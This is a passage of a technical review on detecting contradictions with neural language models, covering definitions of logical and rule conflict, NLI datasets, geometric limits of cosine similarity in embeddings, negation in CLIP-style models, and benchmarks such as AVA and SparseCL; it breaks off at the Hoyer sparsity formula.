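# Detecting logical conflict with neural language models, and the case for symbolic reasoning

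## What logical conflict is, and which kinds of model are asked to find it

Contradiction detection is the task of finding statements that cannot all be true. Researchers have proposed using it to compare candidates' positions in political debates, check intelligence reports, and find conflicting rules in clinical guidelines or staff handbooks. The task is difficult because contradictory statements can have very similar wording. For example, "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" agrees with "The town's population in 2010 was 1,200" and contradicts "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010", even though its wording is closer to the sentence it contradicts. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce a system that searches large collections for passages contradicting a given statement.

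All three sentences have topical similarity because they are about the same town, year and headcount. The first two agree, and the third conflicts with both. Yet the first and third differ by only one number, while the first two differ in most of their wording. A program that measures only shared subject matter or shared words therefore can't identify the sentence that conflicts with the others.

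People easily distinguish whether two sentences are related from whether they agree. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) had ten people judge each of about 10,000 sentence pairs, once for how related the meanings were on a five-point scale and once for whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other. Of the 1,424 pairs labelled as contradictions, 1,306 had an average relatedness of 3 or more, and none fell below 2. In one such pair, a brown horse is near a red barrel in one sentence and far from it in the other. The researchers wrote many of the contradictory sentences by altering an existing one, which raises relatedness, so the proportion would not hold for contradictions that occur naturally.

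### Statements that cannot be true together

Two or more statements are in logical conflict when they cannot all be true in the same circumstances. Logicians call such a set jointly unsatisfiable. If *p* is the town's population in 2010, the first sentence requires *p* = 1,200 and the third requires *p* = 1,400, so no value of *p* satisfies both.

Both sentences could still be false, since the town might have had 1,300 residents. Philosophers call such statements contraries. They use "contradictories" only for pairs such as "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", where exactly one must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction to Aristotle. Work on automatic detection uses "contradiction" for both, so a detected conflict means that at least one statement is wrong, but it doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

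A conflict may also need more than two statements. Suppose every clinic in a county is closed on Sundays, the Elm Street practice is a clinic in that county, and the Elm Street practice is open on Sundays. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

Even the town example relies on the unstated facts that both sentences refer to the same town and that a town has only one population at a time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes inferences that hold by form alone from those that depend on what words mean. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean, but recognizing that "Tom is thin" rules out "Tom is overweight" requires knowing what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Most conflicts in ordinary text are of this second kind, and a program that works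 on form alone will miss them unless someone supplies the necessary knowledge.

### Rules that cannot both be followed

Rules need a slightly different test, because a rule tells people what to do and need not describe a fact. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for searching policy documents, sets two conditions for a rule conflict. Some possible situation must fall within the scope of both rules, and no single course of action can satisfy both. Its example of a false alarm is a leave policy for faculty alongside a stricter one for temporary staff, which do not conflict because no employee is subject to both. Two clauses that give different officials the final say over the same request do conflict.

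A rule can be written as "if *C*, then *A*", where *C* is a condition and *A* is an action. To find a conflict between two rules, a checker has to determine whether *C*₁ and *C*₂ can hold together, and then whether *A*₁ and *A*₂ can. Testing whether both rules can be true is not enough, because they trivially can be in a world where nobody meets both conditions. The leave policies don't conflict because their conditions can't hold together. Other rules have overlapping conditions but don't conflict because their actions are compatible. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements. Preliminary Report and Discussion* (2018) gives the example of three exercise guidelines that recommend different amounts; somebody who exercises for 30 minutes every day probably satisfies all of them.

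Conflicting rules often overlap only partly in scope, and then neither looks suspicious by itself. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, call this a "local conflict". One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of diabetes drug, for patients with type 2 diabetes and reduced kidney function. Another forbids it in patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. The two rules conflict only for a patient with all three conditions. Xie and Du use "intrinsic conflict" for opposed rules with identical conditions, and "implication conflict" where one rule's patients are a subset of the other's.

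If one clause allows a company to keep copies of a document and another forbids it, a company that destroys every copy breaks neither clause, so on a literal reading there is no conflict. Vranes (2006) argued in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory* that lawyers who define conflict this way define it too narrowly. In practice, the newer work also treats such cases as conflicts. Sami and colleagues list permission against prohibition among their seven types of contradiction, and Xie and Du's formulas treat "allow" and "prohibit" as incompatible. The two-condition test still works if a permission is treated as a requirement that the option stay open.

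### The looser standard in language research

Most of the data for training and testing neural models comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the second text follows from the first, and neutral means that the first leaves it open. For contradiction, the field mostly uses a deliberately loose definition. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously", because requiring that no possible world make both true would be too strict to be useful. Under the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory, although each could have sold the other a boat.

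The looser standard requires deciding when two sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but otherwise both can be true. Assuming that every pair of sentences describes the same event has absurd results, such as a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicting one about a sandwich.

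They addressed this problem by using photographs. They showed about 2,500 paid workers the caption of a photo and asked for one caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false (a contradiction). This produced 570,152 labelled pairs. Other annotators rechecked about a tenth of the pairs and agreed more often on contradiction than on either of the other labels. But the labels depend on both captions describing the same photo. All five annotators labelled "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction, though both could easily be true if they described different scenes.

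Definitions of contradiction still vary. The prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines it as a hypothesis that is "most likely false" given the premise. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which covers Hebrew, says the hypothesis must be false and that the premise and hypothesis cannot both be true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the practice "entailment by democracy", because the correct label is whatever typical annotators perceive. This is a reasonable way to study how people read, but it means that a system can apply strict logic faultlessly and still lose marks on an NLI test.

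### Four kinds of system

An embedding model, or bi-encoder, turns each text separately into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the model that Banerjee and Usbeck start from). Training places the embeddings of related texts close together. A program then compares two texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vector lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1. The comparison uses only the two lists, so it cannot recover any detail that the encoding lost, such as the difference between 1,200 and 1,400. Bi-encoders are attractive because they are fast. *Cross-Encoders*, a page of documentation for the SentenceTransformers software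 library, estimates that embedding 10,000 sentences takes about 5 seconds.

A cross-encoder processes both texts together, so it can compare "1,200" directly with "1,400". It outputs either a single score for the pair or a probability for each NLI label. It produces no embedding to store, so every new pair requires a new run. The same 10,000 sentences form about 50 million pairs, which take about 65 hours to process according to SentenceTransformers. The usual compromise is to have an embedding model retrieve perhaps a hundred candidates and a cross-encoder rescore them. In the standard set-up, the cross-encoder receives only the two texts, without the documents around them.

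A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text, and it answers in words. Its input is a prompt, which can include the two statements, instructions on what counts as a conflict, and pages of surrounding material. Some tests require an immediate verdict. The prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, for example, allows only a one-word answer. Other tests let the model write out intermediate steps first, and its verdict then draws on those steps as well as the prompt. Developers train reasoning models to work this way, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. To check whether two rules conflict, a model might identify the people each rule covers, look for someone covered by both, and then compare the actions. Results for an LLM that answers immediately are weak evidence about one that reasons in writing.

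A neurosymbolic system splits the work between a neural model and a program that follows explicit rules. In Xie and Du's version, an LLM does the formalisation, translating ordinary language into formulas. It maps drugs and diseases to standard medical codes, turns them into testable conditions such as "has type 2 diabetes", and assembles these into condition–action rules. Z3, a logic solver, then computes whether two conditions can hold together, whether one implies the other, and whether the actions are opposed. Z3 receives only the formulas, not the original sentences, so its answer is exact for those formulas but applies to the wrong rule if the LLM dropped a condition during translation.

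The first three kinds are purely neural because a trained network alone produces the verdict. Designers also chain them, as Sami and colleagues do with an embedding search followed by an LLM. Such a chain is still purely neural because no separate program applies rules of logic.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a collection holds 100 pairs of statements, 10 of them real conflicts. A detector flags 4 pairs, and 3 of the flags are right. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flagged, here 3/10 = 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

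F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.45 / 1.05 ≈ 0.43

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure (the ordinary average would be 0.525), so a detector that misses most conflicts scores low even if most of the pairs it flags are real conflicts. Plain accuracy hides this problem, because this detector classifies 92 of the 100 pairs correctly, while one that never flagged anything would get 90 right.

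### The strong claim and its rival

Xie and Du make the strongest claim for solvers in their April 2026 paper. They compared their pipeline with four LLMs, including GPT-5, on pairs of rules from Chinese guidelines for SGLT2 inhibitors, and the LLMs missed most of the conflicts. They conclude that LLMs struggle to tell whether related texts are contradictory or consistent, and that "mapping text to Boolean logic is the only reliable path for conflict detection". Boolean logic is the logic of true and false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

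Their explanation is that redundant rules tend to look alike, which suits models trained on similarity, whereas finding a conflict requires checking whether two sets of conditions overlap, and LLMs on their own have no mechanism for that check. Their conclusion about Boolean logic goes much further than the one about LLMs. They found a weakness in four models, but calling Boolean logic the "only reliable path" rules out every purely neural system, including ones that nobody has built yet.

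The rival view attributes the failures to missing context, weak models or badly designed tests. Sami and colleagues provide much of the argument about context. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern leave, overtime or purchasing, and a general rule can appear to contradict another document if the model isn't given the exception in the next sentence. Their system uses no solver, and they attribute its gains to giving the model the surrounding text. They also found that extra instructions about types of contradiction mainly helped models too weak to follow the basic prompt, which suggests that some reported failures are due to the limits of small models rather than of neural models in general.

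The complaint about test design is harder to place, because a bad test can raise a system's score as easily as lower it. Banerjee and Usbeck found that standard benchmarks for retrieving contradictions can largely be solved without reading the query, because the machine-written contradictions in the candidate passages have a recognisable style. Marelli and colleagues had reported a similar flaw years earlier in their own data, where one team could pick out 86.4% of the contradictory pairs just by checking for negative words. Scores like these overstate what a model can do, while a test with loose labels, such as the one on the race car and the lonely road, can understate it.

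If Xie and Du are right, a purely neural system should stay unreliable even when a strong model has the relevant context and time to reason in writing, and adding a solver should make it reliable. If the rival view is right, that context and time should close most of the gap without a solver.

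## Why training for similarity places contradictory statements close together

### Opposites share contexts

Xie and Du's explanation rests on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s. It holds that words with similar contexts have related meanings. A program can therefore build a vector (a list of numbers) for a word from the words that occur around it. This method separates "hot" from "Tuesday" well, but it gives "hot" and "cold" similar vectors because both occur near "water", "weather" and "drinks".

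Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, measured how similar such contexts are. They took 1,358 pairs of strongly contrasting words, such as "agitation" and "calmness", from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They kept one word from each pair and matched it with a synonym ("agitation" with "ferment") and with a random word about as common as the original opposite. Then they scored every pair by how much the two words' contexts overlap. Contrasting pairs averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036.

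So opposites were slightly more alike than synonyms. The difference was statistically significant but only about an eighth of a standard deviation, because scores varied widely within each group. The figures support Mohammad and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of similarity can't be used to distinguish the two relations, but they don't show that any given word is closer to its opposite than to its synonym. Opposites also tend to occur together, in phrases like "from X to Y" and "either X or Y". In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, contrasting pairs appeared within five words of each other much more often than expected by chance, and more often than synonyms did.

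Opposites do not appear in identical contexts, though. Mohammad and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles and Miller removed an adjective from a sentence and found that most people did not confuse it with its opposite. So text does carry some information about polarity, or which side of an opposition a statement is on. In 2016 several groups were trying to capture this information in word vectors. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, noted that "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms, "rumor" with "informal" and its synonyms, and "issue" with both groups. They extended the training objective with a term that used 38,423 pairs of antonyms from dictionaries.

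They scored the vectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a random synonym pair is rated more similar than a random antonym pair (0.5 is guessing). AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. However, the antonyms came from dictionaries, which don't list conflicting numbers such as 1,200 and 1,400.

### What the training loss rewards

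Whole sentences show the same pattern. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the distributional hypothesis. Shared wording is another possible cause. People usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but paraphrase it by replacing many words (*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, 2026). A negated sentence can therefore score as more similar to the original than a paraphrase does, because it keeps more of the same words.

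Neither cause has to be decisive, because developers later train embedding models on pairs of whole texts. That training could move contradictory sentences apart, depending on the examples.

The usual method is contrastive learning. Each example consists of a query, a positive (a text that should end up close to the query) and some negatives (texts that should end up further away). The standard loss, InfoNCE, is set out by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*:

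L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the positive, and each s⁻ is the cosine between the query and one negative. The sum runs over all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss magnifies differences between cosines. Training reduces L by raising s⁺ or lowering the s⁻ values. To save computation, developers usually take the negatives from the other examples in the same batch, so a negative is typically a sentence about an unrelated topic.

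Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the value in *SimCSE* (2021), a widely used recipe for training sentence embeddings, and in later work that follows it, such as *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022). The query is "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010". Its paraphrase scores 0.90, and 31 random sentences each score 0.10. The paraphrase contributes e^(0.90/0.05) = e^18, or about 65.7 million. Each random sentence contributes e^2, or about 7.4, which makes 229 for all of them. The loss is

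L = log(1 + 229 / 65,700,000) ≈ 0.0000035

This loss is so close to zero that further training on the example changes almost nothing. But no negative in the batch differs from the query only in the number or only in a "not", so a model that ignored either could get the same loss. The batch therefore doesn't test whether the model distinguishes 1,200 from 1,400.

If the sentence with 1,400 residents is added as another negative and scores 0.92, it contributes e^18.4, or about 98 million, which is more than the paraphrase contributes. The loss rises to log(1 + 98/65.7), or about 0.91, roughly 260,000 times its previous value. Almost all of the loss now comes from this sentence, and the easiest way to reduce it is to encode the number. A negative that closely resembles the target but is wrong is called a hard negative.

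Even then, training is unlikely to push the contradiction very far away, because the loss depends on the gap between the paraphrase and the negatives. If the paraphrase's similarity score stays at 0.90, the loss is down to about 0.01 once the contradiction's score has fallen to 0.67. The two sentences are then ranked correctly, but 0.67 is still much closer to the paraphrase's 0.90 than to the unrelated sentences' 0.10.

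### Models that do train on contradictions

Some embedding models are trained on more than random negatives. *SimCSE* takes its supervised training data from NLI datasets, with entailed sentences as positives and contradictions as hard negatives. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reports that the combined dataset has about 314,000 pairs for each NLI label. Adding the contradictions raised SimCSE's score on a standard similarity benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2.

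That gain is modest, likely in part because a model can push many NLI contradictions apart without representing polarity. For example, the sentences about a race car and a lonely road in Bowman and colleagues' dataset differ in subject as well as in truth. A model learns about numbers or negation from a hard negative only if the two sentences differ in little else.

The benchmarks also give developers little reason to place contradictory sentences far apart. In the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) tasks, annotators score pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences are equivalent, a 1 means they differ in meaning but share a topic, and a 0 means even their topics differ. The scale has no step for disagreement, so annotators score a contradictory pair on what the two sentences have in common. The relatedness ratings that Marelli and colleagues collected work in much the same way,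 which is why most of their contradictory pairs scored high. A model that gave contradictions the lowest possible cosine would match these ratings less closely and score lower on the benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They had GPT-3.5 make small changes to 31,000 sentences to produce negated and hedged versions, and built 248,000 training examples from them. They used the hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") as positives and the negated ones as hard negatives. The table gives each sentence's cosine similarity to "Global warming is real" for MPNet, the embedding model they started from, and for their retrained version.

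| Sentence | MPNet | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Too little evidence exists to call global warming real (paraphrased) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The flat contradiction scored highest of the three before retraining and lowest afterwards. Retraining also improved results on NevIR, a test that pairs two queries differing in negation with two documents, one right for each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. MPNet scored 8.1%. A score below chance is expected from a model that largely ignores negation, because it ranks the same document first for both queries and so gets one wrong. The retrained model scored 40.6%.

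The model's average on the STS tasks fell from 80.3 to 77.5. Its results on retrieval and clustering fell much more, by about 7 points each, so the scoring of contradictory pairs may not explain the STS drop. Truong and colleagues attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some existing abilities when it trains on something new.

Whether similarity training teaches a model to encode polarity therefore depends on the negative examples. Random negatives provide almost no training signal for polarity, but with well-chosen hard negatives a model can learn to rank a paraphrase above a contradiction. This ranking isn't enough to detect conflict, because a program must be able to tell from the score whether two statements conflict.

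### Reading a high cosine as conflict

One way to do that is to train the model to place contradictory texts close together, so that a high cosine similarity signals a conflict. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPARSECL* that this can't work because cosine similarity is transitive, meaning that two texts A and C that both lie close to a third text B must also lie close to each other. Banerjee and Usbeck apply the same argument to the town example. The sentence that gives the population as 1,200 and its paraphrase both contradict the sentence that gives it as 1,400. If training places both close to the 1,400 sentence, they also end up close to each other, and the detector reports a conflict between two sentences that agree.

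Closeness carries over only up to a point, however. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between A and C can't exceed the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives the corresponding rule for cosines, which also appears in *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021):

cos(A, C) ≥ cos( arccos cos(A, B) + arccos cos(B, C) )

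When A and C each have cosine s with B, the cosine between A and C is at least 2s² − 1. At s = 0.95, each angle is about 18 degrees, so A and C are at most about 36 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.805. At s = 0.7, each angle is about 46 degrees, so A and C can be 91 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.02, as one would expect of unrelated texts. For three texts, the argument is therefore strong only when the scores are high.

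Even a similarity score of 0.95 is not a proof. A detector could classify all three sentences correctly by treating 0.95 as a conflict and 0.805 as agreement, but it would work only if paraphrases lay further apart than contradictions.

The argument becomes much stronger when there are many ways to word each side. Suppose a collection has *n* wordings of "1,200 residents" and *n* of "1,400 residents". Let *s* be the average cosine between the two sides, and *w* the average cosine between different wordings on the same side. Add up the vectors on one side and subtract all those on the other. The squared length of the result is

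2n + 2n(n − 1)w − 2n²s

A squared length can't be negative, so w ≥ (ns − 1)/(n − 1). This means the conflicting pairs can score higher than the agreeing pairs by at most (1 − s)/(n − 1) on average. With ten wordings on each side and conflicting pairs at 0.7, agreeing pairs must average at least 0.667. With 100 wordings, they must average at least 0.697, so a detector would have to separate conflict from agreement using an average difference of at most 0.003. The conclusion of Xu and colleagues therefore holds for a large collection even at moderate scores, though their three-sentence example doesn't establish it.

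### Reading a low cosine as conflict

The convention that seems more natural, with paraphrases scoring near 1 and contradictions near −1, works only when there are no more than two mutually incompatible statements, because three or more vectors cannot all point in opposite directions from one another.

Take *n* statements that are all incompatible with one another, such as different figures for the town's population in 2010, and give each a vector of length 1. The squared length of their sum is *n* plus the cosines of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. If *c* is the average of those cosines, then

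n + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, and so c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

The cosines between n statements therefore can't all be below −1/(n − 1). This limit is −1 for two statements, −0.5 for three population figures and −0.01 for the 101 figures from 1,200 to 1,300. It approaches zero as more figures are included, and a town could have any number of residents.

In an ideal space, unrelated texts would also have a cosine near zero, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs typically differ from zero by about 0.036, so a score of −0.01 is well within the range expected by chance. A detector that looked for such scores would flag two different population figures, but it would also flag a population figure paired with a soup recipe. Training cannot change this, because the bound follows from the geometry alone.

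That leaves the middle of the range for contradictions, which is where training with hard negatives tends to put them anyway. Suppose half of an embedding's similarity score comes from the subject and half from what the text asserts about it. Two sentences about a town's population then score 1 if they give the same figure and 0.5 if they give different figures, while sentences about different subjects score 0. These scores break neither bound, even with 101 figures. But "The town lies on a river" would also score 0.5 against either population figure, because it asserts something else about the same subject. A program therefore can't separate real conflicts from harmless additional facts by the score alone, because it also needs to know whether the two assertions answer the same question.

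### Proofs about negation in image–text models

The boldest claims of impossibility concern CLIP, a type of model that embeds images and captions in one space and compares them by cosine similarity. CLIP is known to handle negation poorly. For example, a search for "a car but no traffic light" tends to return pictures with traffic lights. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no such space could both represent negation properly and place ordinary concepts sensibly.

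Their proof concerns a simplified world. It contains a limited number of concepts, no more than the space has dimensions, and the concepts exclude one another, so nothing is both a chair and a penguin. Each concept has one representative image and one caption. Every embedding has length 1, and cosine is the only score. The encoders are perfect, in the sense that they put each image and caption in the ideal position if one exists. Kang and colleagues then set three conditions for negation:

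- A caption and its negation ("chair" and "not a chair") must be less similar than the negation is to any other caption.
- An image of a chair must match "not a chair" less well than it matches any other caption.
- "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" must be more similar than "chair" and "penguin", because many images fit both negated captions and none fits both of the others.

They first spread *M* concepts evenly, which gives every pair a cosine of −1/(*M* − 1), the same bound as before. They then place "not a chair" where its total similarity to the images of all other concepts, minus its similarity to the image of a chair, is greatest. The vectors of evenly spread concepts add up to zero, so this position is exactly opposite the chair. By the same reasoning, "not a penguin" lies exactly opposite the penguin. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a chair"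 and "not a penguin" have the same cosine as "chair" and "penguin", which violates the third condition.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the maximising step, which the three conditions don't require. The conditions can all hold if the negated captions share a component. For example, suppose three evenly spread concepts have pairwise cosines of −0.5, and a direction *g* is perpendicular to all of them. If "not a chair" is −0.8 times the chair vector plus 0.6 times *g*, and the other negations are built the same way, then the cosine between "not a chair" and the chair, as image or caption, is −0.8. Its cosine with "penguin" is 0.4, and its cosine with "not a penguin" is 0.64 × (−0.5) + 0.36 = 0.04, which is higher than −0.5. This meets all three conditions and needs no more dimensions than the proof allows. The proof therefore rules out one natural way to place negations,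 but it doesn't show that every CLIP-style space must fail.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that "not a cat" is literally true of every image without a cat, so it ought to match all of them well. *SpaceVLM* (2025) uses this idea in a proof sketch about separating cat images from all others with one vector. Its key step uses many images that have nothing to do with cats or with each other. If their vectors are perpendicular, the average cosine between 100 of them and any single vector is at most 1/√100, or 0.1, so no single vector can strongly match everything that isn't a cat. In an idealised space, one vector can still separate the two groups, because a vector opposite the cat vector would score about zero with most images and below zero with cats. A user would then have to treat a score of zero as a match.

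These proofs concern which positions are possible. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines what training rewards, using an argument similar to the example with random negatives. It assumes that an image's embedding is a sum of independent concept directions, and that the amount of each concept is positive if the image contains it and zero otherwise. If two images differ only in whether a dog is present, the caption "a cat without a dog" ranks the image without a dog higher only if the caption's embedding has a negative amount of "dog". But every image that training pairs with this caption has zero "dog", so changing the caption's amount of "dog" doesn't affect how well the pairs match. When embeddings must have length 1, the best match has exactly zero. The model therefore learns to ignore whether a dog is present, because training doesn't reward it for giving images with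 dogs a lower score.

The theorem covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together. The negatives in a batch could still push contradictory items apart, for instance if they included a picture of a cat with a dog. Kim and colleagues argue that hard negatives mostly teach models to respond to negation words in general instead of rejecting the particular concept. Current models may well behave this way, but the claim depends on further assumptions about the training data.

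In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether captions of the form "no X" gave higher scores to images without X than to images with X. CLIP usually scored the image with X higher, ordering only 11.2% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Five variants that other researchers had trained further, most of them specifically on negation, ordered between 9.3% and 19.0% correctly.

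Yet the caption embeddings did contain information about the negation. Alshehri and colleagues split each embedding into the part explained by the concept itself and a remainder. The remainder alone ordered the images correctly about 68% of the time, but the concept part dominated the cosine similarity. When the team instead used CLIP to estimate the probability *p* that X was in the image, and computed 1 − *p* outside the model, accuracy rose to 88.7%. CLIP could therefore recognise the object, and its similarity score failed mainly because it did not apply the negation. The result supports leaving logical operations to a separate step, at least for this type of model. For "neither X nor Y", however, even the remainder favoured the wrong images.

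### Models outside the scope of these arguments

The bounds in this section assume that each text is encoded separately as a single vector and that conflict is judged from the cosine of the two vectors. Cosine is symmetric and gives every text its highest possible score with itself, whereas a good score for conflict would give a text its lowest score with itself. Another way of comparing the same vectors does not necessarily have these limits, and SparseCL and MOLDCAST use scores designed so that the transitivity argument does not apply. The bounds also do not cover the older practice of training a small classifier to predict an NLI label from two sentence embeddings, although the classifier still depends on the information the embeddings retain.

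These arguments apply even less to a cross-encoder or an LLM, because it reads both texts together. It may start with word vectors in which "hot" and "cold" are close, since it also learned from the contexts in which words appear. But the geometry of cosine similarity doesn't prevent it from learning to distinguish a conflicting figure from a harmless extra fact. Xie and Du extend the explanation about similarity training to LLMs, but tests of LLMs themselves are needed to support this.

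## Experiments on embedding models with small changes of meaning

The geometric limits on cosine similarity don't show how often real embedding models confuse agreement with conflict. To measure that, researchers usually write two variants of a sentence, a paraphrase in different words and an altered version that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. A model passes if it places the paraphrase closer to the original.

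Early tests of this kind replaced a word with its opposite or added a "not", and models did badly on them. In *ALIGN-SIM*, for example, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that most of the 13 encoders they tried usually placed a sentence closer to a copy with one antonym swapped in than to a paraphrase. Later benchmarks also alter facts, numbers and relations.

### Wrong statements made from ontologies

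An ontology is a formal description of a field that lists classes and the relations between them. For example, it might include the relation that an online gaming account is a kind of online account. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) introduces AVA, a benchmark built from 163 ontologies on subjects ranging from biomedicine to engineering.

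For each class, they collected everything within two links of it, which gave 50,548 small groups of related classes and properties. They then asked an LLM, Qwen3.5, to write five triplets of sentences about each group. Each triplet has an anchor that states a fact from the ontology, a paraphrase of the anchor, and a wrong statement that reuses the anchor's vocabulary. To make the wrong statement, the LLM might reverse a relation or replace a class with a sibling or with a class that can't share members with it. After filtering, 171,007 triplets remained. The test set consisted of 17,796 of these, taken from ontologies kept out of the training data.

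A model gets a triplet right when the anchor has a higher cosine similarity with the paraphrase than with the wrong statement, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Babaei Giglou and colleagues report a separate score for "hard negatives", the triplets whose anchor and wrong statement score above 90 out of 100 on a measure of shared words that ignores word order. The table shows some of the two dozen models they list.

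| Model | All test triplets | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (best without extra training) | 0.739 | 0.572 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.657 | 0.467 |
| MPNet | 0.636 | 0.427 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.388 | 0.155 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (worst) | 0.217 | 0.135 |
| MPNet after training on AVA | 0.989 | 0.980 |

The abstract puts figures from two different models side by side, 0.739 from the best and 0.135 from the worst. The best model's lead is uncertain because that model comes from the same family as the LLM that wrote the sentences. Babaei Giglou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have benefited from a shared style.

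Outside the Qwen3 family, every model scored below 0.5 on the hard negatives before extra training, largely because of how these triplets were selected. "A mammal is a kind of cat" has exactly the same words as "A cat is a kind of mammal", whereas a paraphrase needs different ones. The filtering also removed triplets in which the paraphrase and the wrong statement shared nearly all their words. A program that only counted shared words would therefore get most hard negatives wrong. MPNet scored 0.427, so something other than the number of shared words often determined its ranking. If the overall score covers the whole test set, MPNet got about 78% of the remaining triplets right.

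Many of the wrong statements may also not contradict their anchors. In one triplet, the anchor is that an online gaming account is a subclass of an online account, and the wrong version is that it is a subclass of an agent. A class can belong to two larger classes, so both statements can be true unless the ontology rules out the overlap. In another triplet, the wrong version is that a gaming account is a type of online chat account. Chat accounts are online accounts in the same ontology, so this implies the anchor, that a gaming account is a type of online account. A model that places such sentences close together hasn't missed a logical conflict. AVA tests whether embeddings reflect a change of meaning, which is necessary but not sufficient for detecting conflict.

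Babaei Giglou and colleagues then trained MiniLM and MPNet on AVA's training triplets. Their simplest loss for an anchor *A*, paraphrase *P* and wrong statement *N* is

L = max(0, cos(A, N) − cos(A, P) + 0.3)

It reaches zero once the paraphrase leads by at least 0.3. A variant that measures distance in hyperbolic space, which suits tree-like hierarchies, did slightly better, and its near-perfect scores are in the last row of the table.

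The improvement hardly carried over to other ontology tasks. When MPNet had to find the parent of each class in the Gene Ontology among many candidates, it ranked 14.8% of the parents in its top five before training, 8.8% after training with the simple loss, and 12.8% after training with the hyperbolic loss. When MPNet matched equivalent classes between mouse and human anatomy, its top-ranked match was correct 85.6% of the time before training and 87.1% after training with the hyperbolic loss.

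Babaei Giglou and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise AVA's particular alterations. This is plausible, since one LLM wrote both the training and the test sentences with the same prompt. The other tasks can't confirm this or rule it out, because finding a parent class depends mainly on topical similarity, and a model could get better at checking relations without getting better at finding parent classes. A more direct check is to hide one of the two texts and see whether the score drops. Banerjee and Usbeck did this for two systems that search for contradictions, SparseCL and their own MOLDCAST.

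### SparseCL and the shape of a difference

Both systems use cosine similarity to find passages on the right subject, and add a second score for conflict. In SparseCL, the second score depends on how the difference between two embeddings is spread over its entries. Xu and colleagues start from an idealised case in which each entry represents one piece of meaning. Changing "1,200 residents" to "1,400 residents" would then alter a few entries a lot and leave the rest unchanged. They hope a rewording will alter many entries slightly.

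They measure this with Hoyer sparsity. If *x* is the difference between two embeddings with *D* entries, then

H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

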